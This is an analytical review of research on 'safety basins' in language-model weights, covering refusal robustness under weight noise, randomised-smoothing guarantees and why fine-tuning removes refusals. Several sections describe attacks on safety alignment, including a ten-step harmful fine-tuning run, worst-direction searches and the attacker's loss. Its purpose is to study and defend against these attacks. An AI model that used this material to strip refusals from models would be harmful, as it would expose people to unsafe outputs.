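Chen and colleagues estimated how common the safe directions are. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. They used a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for finding the range of true proportions compatible with an observed number of successes. With their 100,000 samples, an observed proportion near 90% has a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

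The noise levels are much less certain than the percentages. In the raw results for the same model, the safety score stays unchanged only up to noise of 0.001 per weight, and the coding score has reached zero by 0.006. The appendix also lists one noise level as 0.03, while the main text lists it as 0.003. The most likely explanation is that the values of σ in this test are ten times too large. The 90% would then refer to noise of 0.001 per weight, which agrees with the raw results. Any comparison with a posterior width should allow for this possible tenfold error, which would make the predicted rise in loss wrong by a factor of a hundred.

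The confidence level also applies only to directions drawn at random. It does not cover a deliberate search for the exceptions, such as Chen and colleagues' search for the worst direction.

Basins grow with model size. Across six Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5B model hardly had a basin, and the 32B model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Together with the result for LLaMA2-13B, this is the most consistent pattern in the noise experiments, and posterior width can be tested against it. If refusals broke in the 7B and 32B models at the same expected rise in safety loss, ½σ²·Tr(F), then a model that tolerated twice the σ would have a quarter of the total curvature. The 32B model spreads that curvature over about 4.6 times as many weights, so its average curvature would be about 18 times lower. Assuming the same λ and a negligible prior, its typical safety width would be about four times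 greater.

Nobody appears to have checked this prediction. Confirming it would be encouraging, but ranking the models by number of weights would give the same order. Odgers and colleagues also gave reasons to expect wider mean-field posteriors in larger models, whether or not those models are more robust. A fair test would compare models of similar size whose basins differ, such as the three that Chen and colleagues studied first.

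### Why curvature does not locate the edge

A posterior describes a smooth loss, but a scorer records only whether the model refused. The logit margin z between refusing and complying shows how the two can diverge. Suppose one token decides whether the model refuses, and the model always picks the more probable option. It then refuses whenever z is positive. Small weight noise changes z roughly in proportion to the noise, so over many draws z is roughly Gaussian around its original value, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of z's gradient.

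If a model's probability of refusing is 99.9% before noise is added (z = 6.91), its compliance rate and average loss behave very differently as the noise grows.

| Spread of z | Draws in which the model complies | Average loss | Average loss predicted from the original curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | almost 0% | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.0068 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.11 | 0.009 |
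| 10 | 24% | 1.5 | 0.05 |

When the spread is 2, the loss is almost seven times its original value, but the model still refuses in nearly every draw, so a refusal scorer would see a flat basin. Once the model starts to comply, the loss predicted from the original curvature is less than a tenth of the true loss. The smooth loss can therefore rise while the weights are still well inside the basin, and its curvature at the centre gives little indication of what happens near the edge.

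Two models with the same safety width can therefore have edges at quite different distances. Suppose the width depends on a single weight, and let s be the change in z when this weight moves by one unit.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| s | 1 | 9.49 |
| Curvature, s²·p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Distance at which the model starts to comply, z/s | 2.20 | 0.73 |

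Model D is far more certain to refuse, but a weight change one third as large makes it comply. Its high confidence flattens the loss just enough to offset its greater sensitivity. Measuring s as well as the margin would show the difference, and requires only the gradient of z.

A variational fit can be more informative than the curvature at one point, but it samples the loss only about as far out as the posterior's width. If λ is so large that the posterior lies deep inside the basin, the fit contains almost no information about the basin's edge. The developer could instead choose λ so that the posterior is about as wide as the noise of interest, but it may then be simpler to add the noise and count the refusals.

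The safety loss can also rise while the safety score stays the same, because a model can refuse in different words. Chen and colleagues gave nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B a request for help with hacking into a government database, always taking the most probable next token so that only the weights could change the reply. All nine refused, though their wording differed and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead. A loss that counted only the original wording would have risen even though the model was just as safe. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that a basin is more than the result of a threshold, but we would expect the same result from a threshold between refusing and complying, since there are many ways to word either response.

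Thresholds explain why the basin has a flat floor, but they do not fully explain the step at its edge. In the calculation above, noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so the compliance rate could never exceed 50% on average. ASR may approach 100% because large noise systematically lowers the margin by damaging the features that let the model recognise a harmful request, or because the model produces gibberish, which a keyword scorer counts as compliance. LLaMA2's replies suggest that both happen, with real compliance at α = −0.25 and gibberish at the extremes.

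The sudden rise in ASR also suggests that most harmful prompts depend on the same features and fail together. If each prompt depended on its own set of weights, the prompts would fail at different points and the ASR would climb gradually. But with 20 steps between −0.5 and 0.5, neighbouring measurements are about 0.05 apart, so a rise over any shorter distance would look sudden.

### Variation from one draw to the next

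The formula for expected damage gives an average over many draws of noise, and refusals seem to vary unusually widely around their average. Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise separately to each weight tensor (a block of weights such as one matrix) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusals and below 13% for capabilities. Noise also damaged some capabilities more than others. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its instruction-following score but only 45.1% of its grade-school mathematics score.

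A coefficient of variation can exaggerate such a contrast because it depends on whether one counts failures or refusals. A standard deviation of two percentage points is 67% of an ASR of 3%, but only 2% of a refusal rate of 97%. A large variation would still make sense near a steep edge of the basin, where one draw can leave a model safe and another of the same size can push it out.

The variation between draws contains information that posterior widths lack. At a minimum of a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every weight gives the rise in loss a coefficient of variation of

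√2 · √Tr(H²) / Tr(H)

If a million directions are equally curved, the standard deviation of the damage is 0.14% of its mean, so every draw does almost the same damage. If a single direction has all the curvature, it is 141%. Posterior widths can't distinguish these cases. A large variation in the safety loss would suggest that a few directions have most of the curvature, or that the loss has a gradient, which adds σ²‖g‖² to the variance. Either would be a warning that someone who chose the direction could do far more harm than random noise does.

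A small variation would not rule out a steep direction. In the earlier example with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 999,999, the coefficient of variation is only 0.14%, because the steep direction contributes little to the total. The test must also use the safety loss rather than the ASR, since a threshold can produce large variation by itself.

Experimenters can also add noise to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Adding a fixed random vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, a set of constants it adds to its result. If the layer has no bias, no weight corresponds to the change and the posterior has no width for it. A model could therefore have wide posteriors for all its weights and still be sensitive to activation noise, so the two kinds of experiment are not interchangeable.

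Adding noise to every weight tests only the sum of the curvatures. Testing whether individual widths are informative requires adding noise to only some weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable experiment for its own score, ESI, which ranks weights by their importance to safety. The experiment adds Gaussian noise to the highest-ranked weights, from 0.1% to 5% of the total, and compares the rise in ASR with the effect of adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen weights. The prompts used for scoring differ from those used for testing, so the ranking can't succeed just by fitting one dataset.

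Safety widths can be used to predict the result of such a test. When noise of standard deviation σ is added to only a subset of the weights, the expected rise in safety loss is ½σ² times the sum of those weights' curvatures. If the narrowest 1% of a model's weights have 30% of the total curvature, noise in those weights should raise the loss about 30 times as much as noise in a random 1%. If it doesn't, either the widths are wrong or the noise is too large for the local approximation. Repeating the test with smaller noise would help show which.

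## What noise tolerance guarantees against any weight change

If a model keeps refusing when random noise is added to its weights, a theorem from randomised smoothing bounds the damage from any weight change up to a certain length, including the worst one an attacker could choose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard result for image classifiers, with noise added to the image, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Chen and colleagues applied the technique to the weights of language models.

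### Two overlapping clouds

Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, runs the noisy model on harmful prompts, and repeats this with fresh noise many times. The smoothed score p is the average share of safe replies. If somebody changes the weights by Δ and the developer adds the same kind of noise to the changed model, its smoothed score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

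Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The result needs no assumptions about the network, its loss or the attacker's method. A sketch of the proof follows.

1. With noise, the original weights θ become a cloud of possible models centred on θ. The changed weights become an identical cloud centred on θ + Δ. We know only that a share p of the first cloud is safe.
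2. Imagine an opponent who decides which weight settings are unsafe but can use up only 1 − p of the first cloud. The most damaging choice is the settings that are rare in the first cloud and common in the second.
3. At an offset x from θ, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp(Δ·x/σ² − ‖Δ‖²/2σ²). This ratio depends only on how far x reaches in the direction of Δ. The worst unsafe region is therefore everything beyond a flat wall at right angles to Δ.
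4. For a share p of the first cloud to be safe, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from θ. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the wall by ‖Δ‖, which gives the formula.

The guarantee falls to one half when ‖Δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p), the distance at which the centre of the second cloud reaches the wall. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger distance can be guaranteed from σ and p alone, because a model with such a wall would have the same σ and p.

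### The guarantee in posterior widths

A mean-field posterior gives each weight its own noise level. Dividing every weight by its posterior width turns this noise into standard Gaussian noise, and the same proof then gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Σ^(−1/2)Δ‖)

where Σ is the posterior's covariance matrix. The distance ‖Σ^(−1/2)Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of (Δᵢ/σᵢ)² over all the weights, so it measures each weight's movement in units of that weight's own width. *ANCER* (2021) derives this version for image classifiers. The protected region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the widest weights. If p = 0.9 and two weights have widths of 0.1 and 1, the first can move by 0.128 on its own and the second by 1.28 before the guarantee reaches one half.

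*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) converts such an ellipsoid into a ball whose radius is the smallest width times Φ⁻¹(p). In a model with billions of weights, a single weight with a narrow width would determine the radius, so the ellipsoid is more informative.

The widths only set the units of distance. The developer still has to measure p by drawing weights from the posterior, running the real model with them, and counting safe replies. Because p is measured on the real model, the guarantee holds even if the widths don't reflect a steep direction that runs across many weights. Badly fitted widths weaken the guarantee by lowering p or shrinking the ellipsoid, but they don't make it false.

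The guarantee protects only against changes that are tiny compared with the noise. With a negligible prior, (Δᵢ/σᵢ)² equals λFᵢᵢΔᵢ². At p = 0.9, the guarantee stays above one half only if the predicted rise in safety loss, calculated from the diagonal curvatures, is less than 0.82/λ. A draw from the posterior has a predicted rise of 1/(2λ) per weight, or 3.8 billion/λ in a model with 7.6 billion weights. If every weight in that model moved by the same fraction of its width, the guarantee would fall to one half at about 0.0015% of the width.

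### The numbers for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues work through the case of Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, with σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9. The formula then gives these guarantees:

| Length of the weight change | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Noise of 0.003 in each of 7.6 billion weights has a length of about 262, roughly 68,000 times the length at which the guarantee reaches one half (0.0038). The gap is so large because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to any particular direction. A typical draw moves the weights by only about 0.003 along Δ, and the proof can use only that component.

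Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Moving a thousand such weights, about one in every 7.6 million, by one step each gives a change of length 0.0039, which exceeds the limit. If all the weights were about this size, converting the model from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 would give a change of length about 3, or 800 times the limit.

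Applying the formula to each prompt separately can give a stronger guarantee. If nine prompts in ten have a smoothed score of 0.999 and the rest have 0.009, the average score is 0.9. For a weight change of length 0.0038, the separate guarantees average 87%, while applying the formula to the average score guarantees only 50%. But even for a prompt with a score of 0.999, the guarantee falls to 50% at a length of 0.0093.

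Higher scores do not extend the limit much, because the developer has to estimate p from a finite number of draws. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a distance of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 draws, even if every one gives the right answer. With σ = 0.003, that distance is 0.012.

The appendix's noise level of 0.03, which is probably a misprint, would raise the limit at p = 0.9 to 0.038, but every fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured would still exceed it.

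### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Multiple of the 0.0038 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 |
| Difference between the base and chat models | 26 | 6,800 |
| Difference from the official Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 40,000 |

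Chen and colleagues report these lengths, and other measurements suggest that they are not unusually large. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts the weights that moved by more than 0.000001 when three models of seven or eight billion weights were fully fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The counts range from 1.2 to 2.3 billion, so the overall change in each model was at least 0.035 long, about nine times the limit for Qwen2.5-7B. The true lengths could be much greater, because the counts do not show how far past the threshold each weight moved.

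In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the length of each weight change relative to the length of the model's full weight vector. Several released models had moved by 0.04% to 0.14% during Direct Preference Optimization, compared with 15% or 16% during supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B. If a typical weight in Qwen2.5-7B has a magnitude of about 0.02, its weight vector has a length of about 1,700. Preference optimization would then move the model by roughly 0.7 to 2.4, and supervised fine-tuning would move it by about 270, the same length as the noise.

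In Shiromani's experiments, the gentlest preference-training run on Qwen2.5-7B had changed the weights by 0.017% by the first measurement. Under the same assumption about weight size, that change has a length of 0.3, nearly 80 times the limit.

The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, one step across 7.6 billion weights therefore has a length of about 0.087, or 23 times the limit. The ten-step attack covered less distance than this, perhaps because of rounding. If the optimiser updates bfloat16 weights without keeping a more precise copy, rounding erases many small updates. Shiromani calculates that weights larger than about 0.0005 would never move at that learning rate.

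Chen and colleagues report that the model's refusals collapsed after the harmful fine-tuning run, which produced the shortest weight change in the table. They still classify this change, like all the others in the table, as inside the basin because it is shorter than the noise. A weight change can therefore be thousands of times shorter than noise the model tolerates and still remove its refusals.

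### A guarantee for a model with noise added

Even within the limit, the guarantee does not cover the model an attacker would normally run. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one and certifies that instead. In weight space, the smoothed score is an average over noisy copies of the changed model. An attacker needs only one unsafe setting of the weights and can run the model at that setting without noise.

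Work on watermarks shows how different the two can be. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to give chosen labels to a secret set of images, so that an owner could later recognise a stolen copy. To check a suspect network, the owner adds noise to several copies of its weights and takes the median accuracy on the secret images.

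With σ = 1, the certificate guaranteed a watermark accuracy of at least 51% after any weight change of length up to 1. Fine-tuning exceeded that distance within the first epoch, moving the weights by about 3 at a low learning rate and 20 at a higher one. After 50 epochs at the low rate, beyond the range of the guarantee, a network trained on the CIFAR-10 images still had 100% accuracy on the secret set with noise added, but only 9.4% without it.

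That test is useful to an owner who has the suspect weights and can add the noise. The defender also controls the noise in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a server combines their updates. *CRFL* (2021), which describes itself as the first work to smooth a model's parameters, has the server limit the length of the combined weights and then make the noisy copies itself. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model without downloading it could do something similar when it serves the fine-tuned model.

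Such a company would have to decide how to turn many noisy models into one reply. Cohen and colleagues use a majority vote, which for a chat model would mean running many copies. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once and using the resulting copy. Their theorem shows that a single draw is unlikely to score far below the average, but it applies only if there is a limit on how fast the unsmoothed score can change as the weights move, and a score that jumps from refusal to compliance has no such limit. With a smoothed score of 0.9, one reply in ten may be unsafe, so a user who could request fresh noise might keep trying until they got an unsafe reply.

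Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the noise out. The guarantee then gives no protection, however large σ is.

### Whether a wider basin would rescue the bound

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning moves weights far beyond the guaranteed region. They reply that the bound is loose because it allows for the worst direction, which ordinary fine-tuning does not follow. They add that the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ and that larger models have wider basins.

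The bound is loose for some fine-tuning. The weight change that produces Qwen2.5-7B-1M is 40,000 times as long as the limit, yet it reportedly stays within the region where refusals survive. The bound is much tighter for harmful fine-tuning. The ten-step attack changed the weights by only 18 times the limit, and the noise was about 3,700 times as long as that change. The attack removed refusals from a model without noise, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the distance an attacker needs is closer to the guaranteed limit than to the length of the noise.

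The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ only if p stays the same, and more noise usually lowers p. In tests of Qwen2.5-7B on random directions, doubling the noise lowered the confirmed share of safe directions from 90% to 65%. If these shares are used as p, the formula gives guaranteed distances of 1.28 and 0.77 times the lower noise level, a 40% decrease.

Covering even the ten-step attack at p = 0.9 would require σ of about 0.055, nearly three times the size of a typical weight if that size is 0.02. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score had already fallen to zero at noise of 0.006. If σ stayed at 0.003 and p were raised instead, the chance of an unsafe reply under noise would have to be below one in 10¹²³, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

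Larger models do not clearly close the gap either. Qwen2.5-32B's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, so its guaranteed distance could be about twice as long. But it has more than four times as many weights, and if fine-tuning moves each one as far as in the 7B model, the total change also roughly doubles. Chen and colleagues point to theory in which the movement needed to learn a new task shrinks towards zero as a network's width approaches infinity. They accept that the guarantee does not yet cover a whole fine-tuning run for current models.

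Refusals might be harder to remove from a model with a wider basin, but the bound cannot establish this. Two models with the same σ and p have the same guarantee, even if an attacker would need to move one model's weights only slightly beyond the limit and the other's a thousand times further. Finding that difference would require attacking the models.

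## Why fine-tuning and adversarial changes escape the measure

Safety width predicts the average damage from random noise that is independent of the loss. Fine-tuning instead follows a gradient whose direction depends on data the original developer may never see. The resulting error in predicting damage from fine-tuning depends on how much the curvature of the safety loss varies by direction.

### A hundred steep directions among a billion weights

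At a minimum of the safety loss, a small random change of length r to n weights raises the loss by r²·Tr(F)/(2n) on average, and the worst change of that length raises it by r²·λ_max/2.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has 100 eigenvalues of 1,000 while the rest are 0.000001. The 100 steep directions add 100,000 to the trace, and the rest add about 1,000 in total. The average curvature is therefore about 0.0001, and the curvature along the steepest directions is about ten million times that of a random direction.

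| Change of length 0.1 | Share of its squared length in the steep directions | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.00001% | 0.0000005 |
| Direction at 84 degrees to the steep ones | 1% | 0.05 |
| Along a steep direction | 100% | 5 |

A change at 84 degrees to the steep directions is almost perpendicular to them, yet it does about 100,000 times as much damage as a random change. Fine-tuning can therefore do far more damage than random changes without coming close to the worst direction.

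Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight, or a length of about 316, to raise the loss by 5. The worst change raises the loss by the same amount with a length of 0.1. Repeating the noise test would not reveal this vulnerability, because the increase in loss would vary by only about 14% between draws. A mean-field posterior would also fail to show it if the steep directions were spread across many weights.

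The sharpest directions may be the ones that undo the intended behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour. Across 36 experimental conditions, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. Steering along the sharpest directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on between 53% and 100% of inputs. For refusals in a Llama model, it did so on every input at every layer. The paper studies changes to activations, so its result is only an analogy for changes to weights.

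### Three fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues compared weight changes of matched length in random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions. To search for the worst direction, they trained a weight change to raise the loss as much as possible, rescaling it to a fixed length after every step. This search can miss a worse direction, but the one it found ruined general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety in all three models.

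For the fine-tuning directions, they drew a straight line from Qwen2.5-7B through each of three fine-tuned copies and tested models along it. The line through Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which came from official further training, behaved much like random noise, with refusals surviving over about the same distance. One epoch of training on Alpaca gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. Ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples taught the model to begin its replies with "Sure, here is", and along that line safety collapsed quickly while the other three skills held up.

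The last result conflicts with the paper's summary, which describes harmful fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction and degrading the model's capabilities. Moving in the worst direction ruins the whole model, so most attackers have no use for that direction. An attacker wants a direction that removes refusals and leaves everything else intact, and the ten-step run moved the weights in such a direction.

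These lines show the shape of the landscape over long distances but not where refusals first fail. The ten-step run moved the weights by only 0.071. If the plots use the same spacing as the published results for random noise, the first point after the start is about 600 times as far out as the fine-tuned model.

Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise should be an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because benign training is meant to improve the model, while noise changes the weights at random. Alpaca contains no harmful requests, yet moving the weights in the direction of Alpaca fine-tuning did more damage than moving them the same distance with noise. They avoid the contradiction by calling the Alpaca run "normal" and reserving "benign" for data that resembles the model's original training data. The limit might still hold in practice, since real Alpaca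 runs move the weights much less than the noise does. But whether it holds would then depend on the length of the run as well as its data, and the developer of an open model can't control either.

### How harmless training can curve into a steep direction

If only a few directions are steep for safety, training on mathematics or summarising should miss nearly all of them, as random noise does. Springer and colleagues try to explain why it often doesn't. They propose that training can start out perpendicular to the steep directions and then bend towards them. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and P keeps only the part of a change that lies in the steep directions:

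1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The safety Fisher matrix F has a small number of large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, g has almost no component in the steep directions, so ‖Pg‖ is close to zero.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, g turns towards the steep directions. Formally, ‖F^(1/2)·P·∇g·g‖ is at least some positive number γ, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

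The low-rank requirement is stricter than it looks, because many negligible eigenvalues can add up to a significant total. In the billion-weight example, the tiny eigenvalues sum to 1,000.

After a short training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·∇g·g

The −t·g term is harmless because g is initially perpendicular to the steep directions. The other term points partly along those directions, so the weights drift along them in proportion to t². The safety loss grows with the square of this drift, so it grows as t⁴.

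Fine-tuning can raise the safety loss even when its initial gradient points only along a weight that doesn't affect safety. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, that both start at 0, with a safety loss of 50y² and a fine-tuning loss of −x − xy. Changing x doesn't affect the safety loss, and the fine-tuning gradient at the start points only along x. But once x is above zero, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, x is about t, y is about ½t², and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. If y instead grew at a steady rate of 0.05 because the gradient had a small component along y from the start, the safety loss would be 0.125t².

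| Training time | Safety loss when the path curves | Safety loss with a small steady overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 when the path curves and by 4 when the overlap is steady. In the curved case, the gradient has no dangerous part at the start of training, so a defence that tried to remove it only then would do nothing. The defence would have to keep recalculating the dangerous part as training went on.

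The example also shows that a safety width doesn't account for the fine-tuning loss. The width of y depends on the curvature of the safety loss, which is 100, but the drift comes from the −xy term in the fine-tuning loss. Without that term, the same model would have the same safety width and lose no safety.

The general proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by its curvature, and the error in this approximation can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and so with t³. For small t this is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the growth the proof is meant to establish. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The law may well hold for real models too, but it needs a further assumption about the cubic terms. If the steep directions rotate during training, the coupling must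 also be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace their assumption that the original model is already optimal for safety with a weaker one, that the safety loss rises at least as much as its curvature predicts, up to a cubic error. This still requires the gradient to be zero, because a small step down any slope would lower the loss. Kaya's rounding experiments gave reason to doubt that the gradient is zero in practice. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety conflicted in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, meaning that a step down one loss would raise the other. However, two unrelated directions would conflict about half the time, so the frequency is weaker evidence than the size of the effect would be.

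The theory describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whereas most developers use Adam with much larger steps. Springer and colleagues call safety loss under their condition "structurally inevitable", but they never measured the curvature coupling because it would have taken too much computation. Many ordinary fine-tuning runs may damage safety simply because their gradients overlap with the steep directions from the start.

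### Testing the Overlap Score

The experiments test whether the low-rank structure exists and whether overlap with it predicts harm. Springer and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix fell sharply in every module of both models they examined. If each of their 100 replies contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence about the models themselves.

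For each weight matrix, the Overlap Score is

OS = (R·ΔW)ᵀ · F · (R·ΔW)

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made, written as one long list, and R is the random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the local formula for the rise in safety loss. Unlike a sum of posterior widths, it uses the correlations between weights and the actual direction of the change.

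Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B were fine-tuned on seven datasets. One of them, Alpaca Top 100, contains harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
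| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

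When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. This is encouraging because the financial and medical data contain no instructions to stop refusing. Alpaca Top 100 was the exception. It made both models about as harmful as the bad advice did, but its Overlap Score did not clearly separate it from the benign data. They suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied. GSM8K may be another exception, because it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the bad-advice runs, although they group it with the low-scoring benign datasets.

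For LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues think that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so the original Fisher matrix is no longer a good guide. The formula depends only on the change in the weights, not on how training produced it. Its failure therefore suggests that some of these changes were too large for a local approximation, which would also be a problem for safety width.

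The LoRA results also contradict the claim that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness. Llama scored 1.10 after training on SamSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before. A further test could compare the Overlap Score with the length of each weight change. The score grows with the square of that length, so it might separate the datasets partly because some moved the weights further.

### A basin that is long in one direction

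*AsFT* describes the important directions differently. It defines the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its base model, then measures how far the weights can move along this direction, and along directions found by harmful fine-tuning, before safety drops below a threshold.

| Relative distance tolerated | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
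|---|---|---|---|
| Along the alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

*AsFT* calls the result a "narrow safety basin". The measurements are good evidence that distance to failure varies greatly with direction in all three models. A single number for the width of a basin can't express this variation. Safety eventually fails even in the long direction, because moving backwards along it far enough leads to the base model, which never had the safety training.

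The paper treats movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main source of harm, but being perpendicular cannot be what makes some fine-tuning harmful. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine with the alignment direction was about 0.0006 for the harmful direction and 0.0085 for random directions, yet models tolerate random changes well.

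The comparison with random directions is also odd. We would expect independent directions among seven billion weights to have cosines of around 0.00001, hundreds of times smaller than the reported value. The calculation may have averaged over small blocks of weights, which would make the gap between 0.0006 and 0.0085 hard to interpret.

The defence built on this idea penalises movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, it reduced the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering accuracy on the intended task. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left the share high. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because a penalty on every direction but one also makes the whole weight change smaller, while a penalty on a single direction hardly restricts it.

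Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They extracted the main directions of the change from base model to aligned model, then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful replies. Keeping only the part of each fine-tuning change that lay in the main directions preserved more of the gain in mathematics or harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in random directions. When they trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data, removing the main directions reduced mathematical accuracy faster than removing random ones, with no extra benefit for safety.

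This does not refute Springer and colleagues, who derived their steep directions from safety gradients instead of weight differences. But it suggests that the directions that affect safety may affect everything else too. If so, a developer who divided safety width by capability width would see little difference between the two.

An attack can damage safety but not capability even when both depend on the same sensitive weights. Suppose the safety loss is 50(w₁ + w₂)² and the loss on mathematics is 50(w₁ − w₂)². Each weight has curvature 100 for both losses, so the safety and capability widths are identical. An attacker who raises both weights by the same amount can remove the refusals without affecting the mathematics. Something like this could reconcile the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found with the ten-step attack on Qwen2.5-7B.

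### The attacker follows a different loss

A posterior that captured every correlation between weights would reveal the steep directions of the safety loss, but someone removing refusals minimises a different loss. That loss measures how improbable the harmful answer is, and it can have a large gradient where the safety loss is flat.

Suppose again that one token decides whether the model refuses, with probability p, and that z = log(p/(1 − p)) is the logit margin.

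safety loss = −log p

attacker's loss = −log(1 − p) = −log p + z

The two losses differ by exactly z. For small weight changes, z is roughly linear in the weights, so adding it alters the slope of the loss but not its curvature. Both losses therefore have the same Hessian, and posterior width, like any other measure of curvature, would be the same for both.

The slopes differ greatly. In the table below, slopes and curvatures are with respect to z, and the sensitivity of z to the weights stays fixed. The training time is how long small-step gradient descent on the attacker's loss takes to make compliance as likely as refusal.

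| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the safety loss (size) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Curvature of either loss | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Slope of the attacker's loss | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| Posterior width, relative to p = 0.9 | 1 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Training time, relative to p = 0.9 | 1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

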